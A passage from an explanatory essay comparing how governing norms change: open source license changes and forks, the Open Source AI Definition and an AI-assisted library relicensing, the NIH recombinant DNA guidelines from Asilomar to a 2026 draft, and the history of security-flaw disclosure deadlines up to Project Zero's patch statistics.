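None of these companies could withdraw what it had already released. Anyone could take the last open version and continue developing it under a new name, which is called a *fork*. Eight days after Redis changed its license, the Linux Foundation announced Valkey with the support of Amazon, Google and Oracle. Some of Redis's maintainers joined. Rival companies selling Terraform services backed its fork, OpenTofu, and Amazon led OpenSearch.

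Developers can punish a company that leaves the norm by forking its code, without having to prove that the company broke a law. The company loses outside developers and faces a free competitor that starts with the same code. But a fork needs years of maintenance, and so far most maintainers have worked for businesses that the new license threatened. Hobbyists who felt just as betrayed could not have done it alone. When MongoDB changed its license, Amazon built its own compatible database, and Debian and Fedora stopped distributing MongoDB, but MongoDB kept its customers and its new license.

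It is less clear than the table suggests whether forks brought Elastic and Redis back to open source. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, said in 2024 that the restricted license had worked, because Amazon was by then fully invested in its own fork and customers no longer confused the two products. Rowan Trollope, the chief executive of Redis, also wrote that the change had achieved its goal, but admitted that it had hurt the company's relationship with the community. Both men have an interest in describing a retreat as a success. Still, both companies added the Affero GPL rather than returning to their original permissive licenses. This copyleft license requires anyone who lets people use a modified version over a network to offer them its source code. It satisfies OSI but is still unattractive to many cloud providers.

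The threat of a fork seems to enforce a minimum standard. It did not stop companies from leaving or restore the old terms, but it made leaving hard enough to sustain that two of the four returned to licenses that meet OSI's definition. The forks continue, so users who distrust the companies have an alternative.

### What counts as open source AI

The 1998 definition assumes that a program has source code, which people can read and edit. An AI model consists mainly of *weights*, the numbers that training produces, and nobody can read them that way. In October 2024 OSI published an Open Source AI Definition to adapt the norm. It requires developers to let people use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. They must also release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent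 system. They don't have to release all of the data.

Critics, including the nonprofit Software Freedom Conservancy, answered that training data is to a model what source code is to a program. OSI's defenders replied that developers often can't legally share data such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would exclude nearly every useful model. The defenders are right about the freedom to modify a model, since people who adapt one usually start from its weights and do well without the original data. But anyone trying to find out why a model has a certain bias, or whether someone planted false documents in its training set, needs the data, so the critics are right about the freedom to study it.

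The dispute soon turned to who may change the norm. Bradley Kuhn of the Conservancy and the lawyer Richard Fontana ran for OSI's board in early 2025 on a shared platform that included repealing the AI definition. OSI excluded both from the results after a conflict over an agreement it required candidates to sign.

Many developers ignore both definitions. Meta has called its Llama models open source, although its license forbids some uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Other developers worried that people would misuse released weights, so they wrote what they call responsible AI licenses. The researchers who built BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, banned certain uses and required anyone who passed on a modified model to pass on the bans too. They borrowed this requirement from copyleft, but used it to spread restrictions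 that the 1998 definition excludes.

A fork threatens these developers less than it threatened Redis, because anyone can adapt weights that Meta has released but few can afford to train a competitive successor. Law may matter more. The European Union's AI Act exempts open source models from some duties, and in July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines under which models don't qualify if their licenses limit use to research or restrict use above a certain number of users. Part of the 1998 norm is now a condition for the exemption.

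### Rewriting a program to escape its license

OpenSSL's developers had to replace only ten commits, but AI systems now make it practical to replace a whole program. chardet is a widely used Python library that detects a text's character encoding. Meeker recounts in *The Chardet Controversy* that Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a milder relative of the GPL, and that his online projects vanished in 2011. Dan Blanchard, who later maintained chardet, wanted it in Python's standard library, but the license was an obstacle and he could not change it. In early March 2026 he released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT license, after rewriting the library with Anthropic's model Claude.

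Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to do this. Copyright protects the way a programmer expresses something in code, but others may write different code that does the same job. Companies that copy a rival's product therefore often use a *clean room*, in which the programmers have never seen the original. Blanchard had worked on the original for years, so Pilgrim argued that calling the result a complete rewrite made no difference. In a defense quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Blanchard says he started in an empty repository without access to the old code and told Claude not to base anything on code under the LGPL or GPL. That instruction is weak evidence that the new code is independent, because Claude may have learned from chardet's public code during training, and an instruction can't undo that.

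The better defense is to compare the two texts. Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis so far for requiring the new version to carry the LGPL. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), he said that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified any protected material from the old version in the new one. A clean room is a way to avoid copying and to prove that none took place, but its absence does not show that copying occurred. On the evidence public by late March, Blanchard therefore had the stronger legal case, though no court had considered it.

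*License Laundering with a Large Language Model* (2026) predicts a thousand similar disputes, since every popular library under the LGPL or GPL is now a target. Copyleft has always depended on rewriting code being harder than complying with its license. That may no longer be true for a small library with good tests. A maintainer who once needed every contributor's consent to change the license may now be able to rewrite the library in a few days instead. A program like the Linux kernel is much harder to replace, because a rewrite would also have to work with a huge range of hardware and win the trust of the original's users.

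## Recombinant DNA guidelines: strict rules written to be loosened

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) set the rules for recombinant DNA research and could change them for every laboratory it funded, whereas an open source project may need the consent of hundreds of contributors to change its license. NIH issued strict rules in 1976 and by July 1981 had exempted most of the research they covered. It was much slower to reconsider which techniques should trigger the rules and who should have to follow them.

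### From a postponed experiment to federal rules

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the rules to an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning in 1971. Berg wanted to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, to DNA that could enter the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called him to object that *E. coli* lives in the human gut. After talking to other colleagues, Berg postponed that part of the work.

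Two years later such experiments had become much easier. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen joined two plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can exchange, using an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts. Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy gave the job to Berg. In July 1974 his committee asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or new toxins, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. It also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

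The Asilomar meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. On the last morning the organizers handed out a statement they had written overnight. Participants agreed overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards. They then approved the whole statement shortly before lunch, although Cohen protested that he had not seen the final wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had helped launch the pause, and Joshua Lederberg, who had worried aloud about recommendations "crystallizing into legislation".

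The next day NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The committee finished a full draft that December. NIH's new director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on a public hearing in February 1976 and issued the NIH Guidelines on 23 June.

### Physical and biological containment

At that hearing the microbiologist Roy Curtiss divided the risk into the probabilities that a bacterium would escape from the laboratory, that it would survive outside, and that it would then do harm. The overall risk is the product of the three, so it is close to zero if any one of them is. *Physical containment* (equipment and working practices) lowers the chance of escape. *Biological containment* (using organisms too weak to live outside the laboratory) lowers the chance of survival. In 1976 nobody could quantify the probability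 of harm.

The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, and each included the precautions of the one below it. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, compares the lowest to a hospital's microbiology laboratory.

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practice for handling moderately dangerous microbes |
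| P2 | Restricted access during hazardous work, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for some steps |
| P3 | A separate laboratory with inward air flow, and safety cabinets for any step likely to produce a mist |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves, airlocks, showers, and decontamination of all air and waste |

Even the ban on mouth pipetting changed lab practice. Fredrickson recalls that virologists commonly sucked cultures into a glass tube with only a cotton plug between the liquid and their lips.

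Some people doubted that such precautions would be enough. Peter Barton Hutt, a lawyer, told the hearing that physical containment depends too much on fallible people, so protection against any real risk had to come from the organism itself. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, had promoted this idea at Asilomar.

Most researchers worked with K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s. When people and calves swallowed billions of K-12 bacteria, the bacteria usually failed to settle in the gut. K-12 with certain standard plasmids or viruses counted as EK1, the lowest level of biological containment. EK2 required researchers to weaken the bacteria further, for example by making them dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature, or sensitive to sunlight and bile, and EK3 was stricter still.

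The *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, an NIH document with comments from the 1976 hearing, describes the test for EK2. To meet it, no more than one in 100 million bacteria could preserve the inserted DNA under conditions that imitated nature, either by surviving or by passing the DNA to a hardier one. Testers might therefore mix the crippled bacteria with other strains, withhold the nutrients the crippled ones needed, and look for the inserted DNA in all the strains.

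If a spill released a million EK2 bacteria that just met this standard, the expected number that perpetuated the DNA would be 0.01. But ten liters of dense culture can hold about 10 trillion bacteria, and at the same rate about 100,000 of them would perpetuate it. This helps explain why NIH required special approval for certain experiments above ten liters.

The guidelines also ruled out six kinds of experiment for the time being. These included experiments with DNA from the most dangerous microbes, experiments with genes for potent toxins, and the release of altered organisms unless tests had left no reasonable doubt of their safety.

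### A promise of revision without a procedure

The proposed guidelines had two revision clauses. Containment was to start high and change only after "a substantiated change in the assessed risks", and NIH was to review the guidelines at least once a year. The final text repeated the promise of frequent revision but gave no procedure for it.

That omission mattered more than the promise. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, thought the rules needed revision within six months, yet they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. RAC began redrafting them in January 1977 and published a proposal that September. After a hearing in December and more meetings of specialists, NIH published a new version in July 1978, mailed it to more than 2,500 people, and held another hearing. The revised rules came out in December 1978 and took effect on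 2 January 1979.

Opponents of the research had found NIH's rulemaking easier to challenge than the biology. A 1969 law required federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before any action that would significantly affect the environment. NIH had issued the guidelines first and did not finish its statement until October 1977. In May 1977 opponents filed two lawsuits, one to stop all recombinant DNA research and the other to block an NIH experiment designed to measure the risk. Blocking the experiment would have denied NIH some of the evidence that its own revision clause required. A court ruled for NIH in the second case in March 1978.

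The 1978 revision added a procedure for changing the guidelines. Anyone could propose a change, and NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before a RAC meeting. The committee discussed it in public and voted, and an NIH official made the final decision. NIH also enlarged RAC to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to come from fields such as law, ethics or public health. Talbot lists 13 sets of changes between April 1979 and August 1982, about one every three months.

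### How far the rules loosened

Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress, describes the main revisions.

| Revision | What changed |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment in general; experiments that NIH judged least hazardous became exempt |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some K-12 experiments; many K-12 researchers had to notify only a local committee |
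| November 1980 | Lower containment for additional host organisms; further changes to notification |
| July 1981 | Research with K-12 and a few other hosts became exempt |
| April 1982 | A new text kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH money and required prior review of certain experiments |

About 80 percent of studies used K-12, so the July 1981 exemption covered most of the field. Laboratories could also adopt the change without the coordination that DNSSEC needs. A laboratory benefited from a lower containment level as soon as NIH allowed it, whatever other laboratories did, and a scientist who had built a P3 room could keep using it.

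In April 1981 RAC discussed a proposal to go further from Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist, and David Baltimore, who had helped write the 1974 call for a pause and had opened the Asilomar meeting. Their proposal would have turned the guidelines into a voluntary code of practice, with lower containment for most experiments and no penalties, but kept the list of prohibited experiments.

A working group under Susan Gottesman opposed making the rules voluntary, but RAC drafted a voluntary version that autumn. The draft replaced the prohibitions with warnings against cloning toxin genes or putting drug resistance into organisms that lacked it. Gottesman then offered an alternative that kept the rules mandatory for institutions that received NIH money, and in February 1982 RAC chose it by 17 votes to 3.

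RAC's members had lowered the containment levels and exempted most experiments, but they refused to give up enforcement. By 1982 few researchers still faced heavy requirements, so keeping enforcement imposed little burden. It may also have reassured the towns and states that had made the NIH rules mandatory in their own laws and could have written stricter ones.

### The evidence for relaxing

The first relaxation relied mainly on expert judgment. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists concluded that K-12 is harmless and that inserting foreign DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen. A microbe needs many traits at once to cause an epidemic, and Talbot notes that these experiments usually added one gene or less to a bacterium that already had thousands. This argument concerned Curtiss's third probability, the chance that a surviving bacterium does harm. In 1974 Curtiss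 had wanted tighter restrictions than Berg's committee did, but by 1977 his own work on K-12 had persuaded him that the strain posed no real danger.

Much of the relevant knowledge already existed in 1975. Fredrickson later regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines had not consulted experts on infection, who understood better how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic strain. At Asilomar, Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, had asked members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. The panel members sheepishly admitted they had too little.

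Experiments played a smaller part at first. In 1976 Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, had urged NIH to carry out the most hazardous experiments itself under P4 conditions, so that the results could guide later rules. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12. In 1979 they reported that mice that swallowed the live bacteria did not become infected. This was direct evidence, but only for one virus in one bacterium. NIH did not propose its general program of risk experiments until April 1979, after the first relaxation had taken effect.

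Talbot reports that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of clones without any demonstrated hazard. A million independent trials without an accident would give 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about three in a million, but these trials were not independent. Most used K-12, and many took place under containment, so they are good evidence about routine work with K-12 but weak evidence about the experiments that NIH had ruled out.

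Katja Grace reviewed the case in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. According to MIRI, she found that the dangers that prompted the Asilomar meeting were "effectively nonexistent", and that experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. She also found that the meeting appears to have improved laboratory safety in general.

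### Pressure from scientists and from Congress

The people best able to judge the risk also had the most to gain from looser rules. Molecular biologists needed NIH's approval for every change to an ongoing project, which Fredrickson says particularly irked them. Drug companies talked with NIH about their own problems before the 1978 revision, and representatives of local biosafety committees wrote the letter that led to the July 1981 exemption. The European Molecular Biology Organization worked with NIH in what *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* calls "coordinated efforts to relax the US guidelines". The 1978 text also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them, which reversed the burden of proof set in 1976.

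They could be right despite their stake in the outcome, and the later safety record supports them. But NIH both funded the research and set its rules, so critics had reason to want someone else to decide.

Some of those critics turned to local government. On the day NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its first public hearing on recombinant DNA, as *A Controversy On Tape* recounts. The council soon called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a board of residents who, by Talbot's account, had known nothing about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few additions, and the council agreed.

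Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978. Some would have licensed laboratories, and others would have stopped all recombinant DNA research until someone had assessed the risk. In February 1977 NIH invited leading scientists to read parts of the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. Scientists and their organizations then lobbied hard against it. Two major bills passed committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

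This threat helped to get the guidelines issued, because by 1976 the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were weakening and NIH feared that communities would otherwise impose their own rules or bans. It then encouraged scientists to accept NIH's rules as the milder option. If Congress had written the containment levels into a statute, every reduction might have needed another act of Congress. NIH, however, could change its grant conditions four times a year. Fredrickson thought formal agency procedures would also have left less room to respond to new findings.

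### The case for staying strict

Robert Sinsheimer, who led the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, objected that an escape would be irreversible. He told the 1976 hearing that a government can stop production of a pesticide such as DDT, but an escaped organism goes on reproducing. He wanted researchers to replace *E. coli* with microbes that have no association with people or animals.

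Berg replied that *E. coli* offered the best chance of building a safe host because biologists knew it so well. He added that one could imagine equally frightening accidents with any other organism. Baltimore pointed out that DNA has recombined in nature for aeons. Sinsheimer answered that research would make dangerous combinations many orders of magnitude more likely.

The philosopher Daniel Callahan focused more on who should get the benefit of the doubt than on the biology. He argued that scientists have no moral obligation to do this research but are obliged not to cause harm, so policy made under uncertainty should favor the "worriers". He still considered the proposed guidelines reasonable and prudent.

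Sinsheimer's fears about *E. coli* have not come true. His argument about irreversibility is still a good reason to start with strict rules, because NIH could lift an unnecessary precaution later but could not recall an organism that had spread. The argument doesn't establish how strict the rules should be or how long they should last. For K-12, the evidence from Falmouth was a better guide to both. The Falmouth conclusions are much less reassuring for organisms that already infect people.

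### Technique, funding and weapons

NIH revised the containment levels far more readily than the scope of the guidelines. The guidelines cover researchers who join or synthesize DNA or RNA, even if the resulting organism is harmless, but may not cover those who make a virus more dangerous by passing it repeatedly through animals. Defining the scope by technique made sense in 1976, because the technique was new and easy to recognize, and nobody could yet say which results were dangerous. But Fredrickson notes that the definition of recombinant DNA had still not changed in 1990, long after biologists had learned that the technique was not the main hazard.

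NIH did add some kinds of research to its guidelines. RAC set up a working group on rules for plants and animals in 1987, and NIH (1994) was still describing the background to those rules seven years later. Changes to cover gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a population faster than normal inheritance would, took less time. NIH proposed them in August 2023 and made them final the following April (NIH 2024). Coverage under each addition still depended on how the researcher had altered the organism.

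The limit on who had to comply also survived. The 1976 guidelines bound only institutions with NIH money, though other federal agencies soon adopted them. Companies could comply voluntarily, and 51 had registered their safety committees with NIH by 1983. Several asked NIH for permission to grow large volumes of bacteria that made insulin or other drugs, though the law did not require them to ask. Approval may have helped a company facing a nervous public, but NIH could not compel companies that stayed out to comply.

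In June 1982 RAC also declined to prohibit the use of recombinant DNA for biological weapons. Its members concluded that a 1972 international convention already covered such work. It did, but the convention binds governments, while a clause in the guidelines would have given NIH its own grounds for withdrawing a laboratory's funding.

### Who set the agenda at Asilomar?

Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study how science, law and democracy affect one another, argue that scientists narrowed the debate from the start. In their view, the people at Asilomar defined the problem as laboratory safety, which they were best placed to judge, and set aside questions about what the technology was for and who should control it. Scientists later held up the meeting as a model, along with its assumption that experts should decide which questions the public needs to discuss.

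There is good evidence for the first part of this criticism. Berg chose the final list of participants. The activist group Science for the People sent the meeting an open letter, whose signatories included molecular biologists, saying that scientists alone could not regulate this work wisely. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant who voted against the final statement, later wrote that the meeting had lacked "ecologists with a global point of view". RAC, too, began with 14 members, all scientists.

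The organizers did invite 16 journalists, as well as lawyers, who told the scientists that the public would insist on a say. Berg later answered the broader criticism by saying that applications such as altering human genes were still far off. The participants had three and a half days to deal with an immediate safety problem, and they expected society to take up the other questions as those became more pressing.

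RAC's later history partly supports him. After *Splicing Life*, a report on human genetic engineering, RAC agreed in April 1983 to help NIH respond, and a working group recommended that RAC oversee early attempts to transfer genes into people (*Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*). RAC reviewed its first such protocol in 1989 (*How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*). NIH then reduced this role as well. NIH (1996) proposed to end RAC's approval of individual experiments and cut its membership to 15, and a 2016 revision limited its reviews to exceptional cases.

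So a committee that scientists had set up for laboratory safety did take on a major ethical question before gene therapy became common. Berg's answer works less well for weapons, since RAC declined to take up that question when it came before the committee in 1982. His answer also leaves out who decides when a question is pressing enough to discuss, which is Jasanoff and Hurlbut's main concern.

Asilomar's reputation has nevertheless lasted. AI researchers went there in 2017 to draw up their own principles, and about 300 people gathered there in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. The 2025 agenda was much wider and included biological weapons, synthetic cells, organisms designed for release and the use of AI in biology. But no agency was ready to adopt the results as rules the next day, as RAC had done in 1975.

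### The proposed replacement

NIH now plans to replace the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, contains a draft policy for laboratory research with any *biohazard*. The term covers genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants, but also toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that can spread disease), and unmodified microbes that cause human disease. The policy applies only if the research poses a known or potential risk to human health. A comparison by NIH (2026) shows that the draft tightens some requirements and eases others.

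| | Current guidelines | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified human pathogens | Outside the rules | Covered |
| Genetically modified plants | Covered | Outside the rules |
| Lowering containment | NIH must approve every case | NIH approves initial requests for the two most dangerous groups of agents; local committees approve those for the group below |
| Review of low-risk work | The full local committee, where the rules require approval | One member or a few may approve listed types |
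| Accidents | Significant ones go to NIH | Lower-risk ones stay with the institution, but it must post every report on a public website |
| Proof of compliance | Annual updates on the local committee | A written assurance that NIH must approve every four years |

The draft fixes the oldest oddity in the rules, that a scientist could need a committee's approval to modify a harmless microbe but not to grow a dangerous natural one. But the policy would no longer cover modified plants, or plant pathogens that cannot make people ill, even if they might damage crops or wild plants. Other agencies may still regulate them.

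A separate policy from July 2026 goes further in judging research by its results. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society by making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or infect new hosts. The ban also covers mirror organisms, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Earlier federal policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026).

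A biologist knows in advance whether an experiment uses a technique such as joining DNA, but may not know whether the outcome will be a virus that spreads more easily. The policy therefore creates a category for research that might produce a banned result, and an independent body must review such projects before an agency can fund them. If a funded project unexpectedly appears to produce a banned result, the scientist must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

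Neither text binds companies that take no federal money, a gap NIH left in 1976. The NIH draft applies to all research at an institution that takes any NIH money, including research funded by others, but not to a company that takes none. The July policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, and warns that not doing so may count against them if they later apply for federal money. One of its footnotes acknowledges that stopping the most dangerous research everywhere in the United States would require a new law.

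NIH took comments on its draft until 19 October 2026. It had planned to publish the final policy that fall, according to its February presentation *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026), but had not done so by early December. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so the existing guidelines will remain in force until at least June 2027.

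## Vulnerability disclosure: deadlines set by those who find the flaws

People who find security flaws have revised the disclosure window, the time they wait before publishing a flaw, several times since 2000, though no agency like NIH sets it. In November 2026, Google's flaw-hunting team and the AI developer Anthropic both announced that they would cut the window from 90 days to as few as 30.

### The case for publishing and the case for waiting

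Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser that lets a malicious page take over a computer. If the researcher publishes the details, attackers can use them until the maker releases a patch and users install it. The researcher can instead tell only the maker, but the maker can then put off the repair. Fixing the flaw takes engineers away from other work, and customers who don't know about it won't complain. Meanwhile, an attacker may find the same flaw independently.

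People who favor *full disclosure* want finders to give everyone all the details of a flaw at once. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) summarizes their argument that users can then protect themselves immediately and makers come under pressure to act. One reader commented on the post that few administrators know enough to protect themselves this way, and that most home users never see such reports. Under *responsible disclosure*, as most makers used the term, the finder told only the maker until a patch was ready. That protects people who can do nothing except install updates, but only if the maker produces a patch.

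### Mailing lists and the pressure on Microsoft

Carnegie Mellon set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm spread across the internet. Its advisories warned of flaws but were often too vague to show how an attack worked. According to Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs*, Scott Chasin reacted in November 1993 by starting Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could post a flaw without waiting for an intermediary to edit the report. The first archived post concerned a recent CERT advisory, and a reader thanked the poster for sparing him the "legal noise".

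Elias Levy, known as Aleph One, ran the BUGTRAQ list. His *Usage guidelines for BUGTRAQ* (1996) invited members to post *exploits*, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. He later explained that many makers called a flaw "merely a theoretical problem" until somebody wrote an exploit, according to Government Technology's *CERT Crafts New Policy for Publishing Software Flaws*. Opponents answered that exploits armed attackers and that pressing makers this way amounted to extortion.

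Microsoft became the main target. In 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free software developer, released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT. Microsoft denied that the tool exploited a flaw and advised customers to protect their administrator accounts. After several more years of public embarrassment, Bill Gates declared security the company's highest priority in 2002, and Microsoft hired some of its former critics. Goerzen and Coleman give the hackers' campaign much of the credit, though they rely partly on interviews with its participants.

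### Two policies from 2000

Makers often complained that finders had never given them a chance, or appealed to an unwritten standard of advance notice. A researcher known as rain forest puppy wrote a standard down in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000), telling Bugtraq's readers that the policy would govern only the author's own reports and that anyone else could use or modify it.

*Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000), which followed more than 400 suggestions, gave makers five working days to reply to a report and asked them for an update at least every five working days after that. The policy set no deadline for the repair and allowed a cooperating maker whatever time it reasonably needed, but a maker that stopped responding could expect the finder to publish. The author pointed out to makers who wanted more than five days that finders technically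 owed them nothing.

CERT/CC's 45-day rule, which followed that October, was a different kind of deadline because it applied whether or not a patch existed. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) listed exceptions, such as when attackers were already using the flaw or the repair required changing an established standard. CERT/CC continued to withhold exploits. Levy called the policy a step in the right direction. Allan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days".

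A maker could satisfy RFPolicy for a long time by sending regular, plausible updates, but could not extend CERT/CC's deadline that way. A fixed number of days, however, does not adjust for how hard a flaw is to repair. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still gives the same 45 days and the same exceptions.

### A draft that the IETF would not adopt

In February 2002 two security specialists tried to get the IETF, the internet's standards body, to adopt a common disclosure procedure. *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) proposed that makers acknowledge a report within 7 days and try to fix the flaw within 30. Finders would grant extensions to makers who acted in good faith. After releasing a patch, a maker could ask the finder to withhold the details for up to 30 more days while customers installed it.

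That December, Valdis Kletnieks, an IETF participant, recalled that participants had generally thought the draft good and reasonable. But many felt that an organization for technical protocols should not set rules for human conduct. Christey said that he and Wysopal had therefore withdrawn it, and that no equivalent organization existed for "best human practices". Agreeing on a text would have been difficult anyway. Ten early reviewers had sent about 600 comments, and even the 30 days' notice was controversial, because some researchers wanted less and some makers wanted more. The draft expired on 10 October 2002, according to the IETF.

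By contrast, *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure* (2002), an announcement from that July, invited people who felt that Bugtraq had changed for the worse to join an unmoderated list. Finders thus had no agreed standard, but they could still publish their own policies, as rain forest puppy had done.

### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

The word "responsible" also caused a dispute. In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it to Microsoft. Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Revises Policy on Reporting Security Flaws* (2010) reports that Ormandy said publishing the flaw helped people work on the problem together, while Microsoft said it helped hackers spread malicious software.

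On 20 July Google argued that software makers were using the principles of "responsible" disclosure to delay fixes, sometimes for years. The name also implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible. Google suggested 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing critical flaws in widely used software, and said it would support its researchers if they published after a missed deadline.

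Microsoft proposed a new name two days later, but its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) kept most of the old practice. Finders and software makers would still try to agree on when to publish, ideally when the patch came out. If attackers were already using the flaw, the two sides could release some details earlier. "This isn't a drastic departure at all," said Mike Reavey, director of Microsoft's security response center, in Computerworld's *Drop responsible from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges*.

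The new name removed an insult but did not change who controlled the timing. Google's 60-day deadline did more to change that, because a deadline lets the finder publish without the maker's agreement. Most people now use "coordinated disclosure" both when the maker controls the timing and when the finder sets a deadline, so two organizations can support it and still disagree about whether a finder may publish an unpatched flaw.

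### Why a finder needs nobody's consent

In July 2014, Google announced Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. For more than a decade before that, Google's researchers had let makers choose the publication date, but many fixes took over six months and some never arrived (Project Zero, 2019).

A finder can impose a deadline alone because they already have the information and can easily publish it without other finders doing the same. The maker can't block publication or take the information back afterwards, so it has to finish the patch in time to avoid publication of an unpatched flaw. The deadline works only if the maker believes the finder will publish, and each exception makes that less believable. Project Zero lists ten exceptions among 2,103 cases.

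Microsoft soon tested the promise. On 11 January 2015 Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the patch. Lemos (2015), in *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*, quotes Chris Betz of Microsoft as saying that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'" and that customers might suffer. Paul Ducklin of the antivirus company Sophos added that patches for Google's own Android system often took months or years to reach phones, if they arrived at all.

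Betz had a good point about the two days, since users gained little from getting the details on a Sunday instead of the following Tuesday. In February 2015 Google added a 14-day grace period for makers that had scheduled a patch, and stopped deadlines from falling on weekends and US holidays. It kept the 90-day deadline and extended it to the rest of the company, where it replaced a 60-day deadline. Ducklin's objection was harder to answer, because a deadline for releasing a patch doesn't help people whose phones never receive it.

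Google also invited other researchers to copy the policy word for word. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) of modzero, a small security company, copies it almost exactly, including the sharing of details "with the defensive community after 90 days". *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) describes 90 days as the industry's usual starting point, although some organizations kept other deadlines. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to makers, allowed 120 days, down from 180 before 2015.

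The law limits researchers' power to publish flaws. Companies have threatened researchers with legal action under laws against hacking and circumventing copy protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

### How fast makers patched

By February 2015, makers had fixed 154 of the flaws that Project Zero had reported, 85 percent of them within 90 days. Among fixed flaws reported since October 2014, 95 percent were fixed within 90 days. But this second group excluded flaws still unpatched in February, when the oldest reports in it dated back only about 135 days, so it could not include the slowest repairs.

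Schoen (2022) analyzed the flaws that Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021. For those that makers had fixed, the results were:

| Maker | Flaws | Patched by day 90 | Average days to patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 73 | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 61 | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 53 | 44 |
| Linux | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| All makers | 346 | 294 | 61 |

Makers patched another 34 flaws during the grace period and missed the deadline entirely for 18. Schoen suspects that Microsoft was slow partly because it releases most patches once a month.

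The average time to patch fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. Much of this decline may come from a change in what Project Zero studied. Schoen grouped together the makers that received fewer reports, and their average fell from 63 days to 29, but he warns that the team may have looked at different products. If that group had stayed at 63 days, and each maker had received the same share of reports as in 2019, the overall average would have fallen only to about 62 days.

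The record looks similar over a longer period. Of 1,927 flaws between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025, makers patched 1,629 within 90 days and 238 within the grace period. They had no patch ready for the other 60, or 3 percent. Project Zero also reports that one maker responded 40 percent faster over seven years, and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

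These results are much better than Google's experience before 2014, so deadlines probably sped up repairs for the flaws that had them. The results are weaker evidence about other flaws. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, and a maker that does this may leave a more dangerous flaw waiting.

### Time to install the patch

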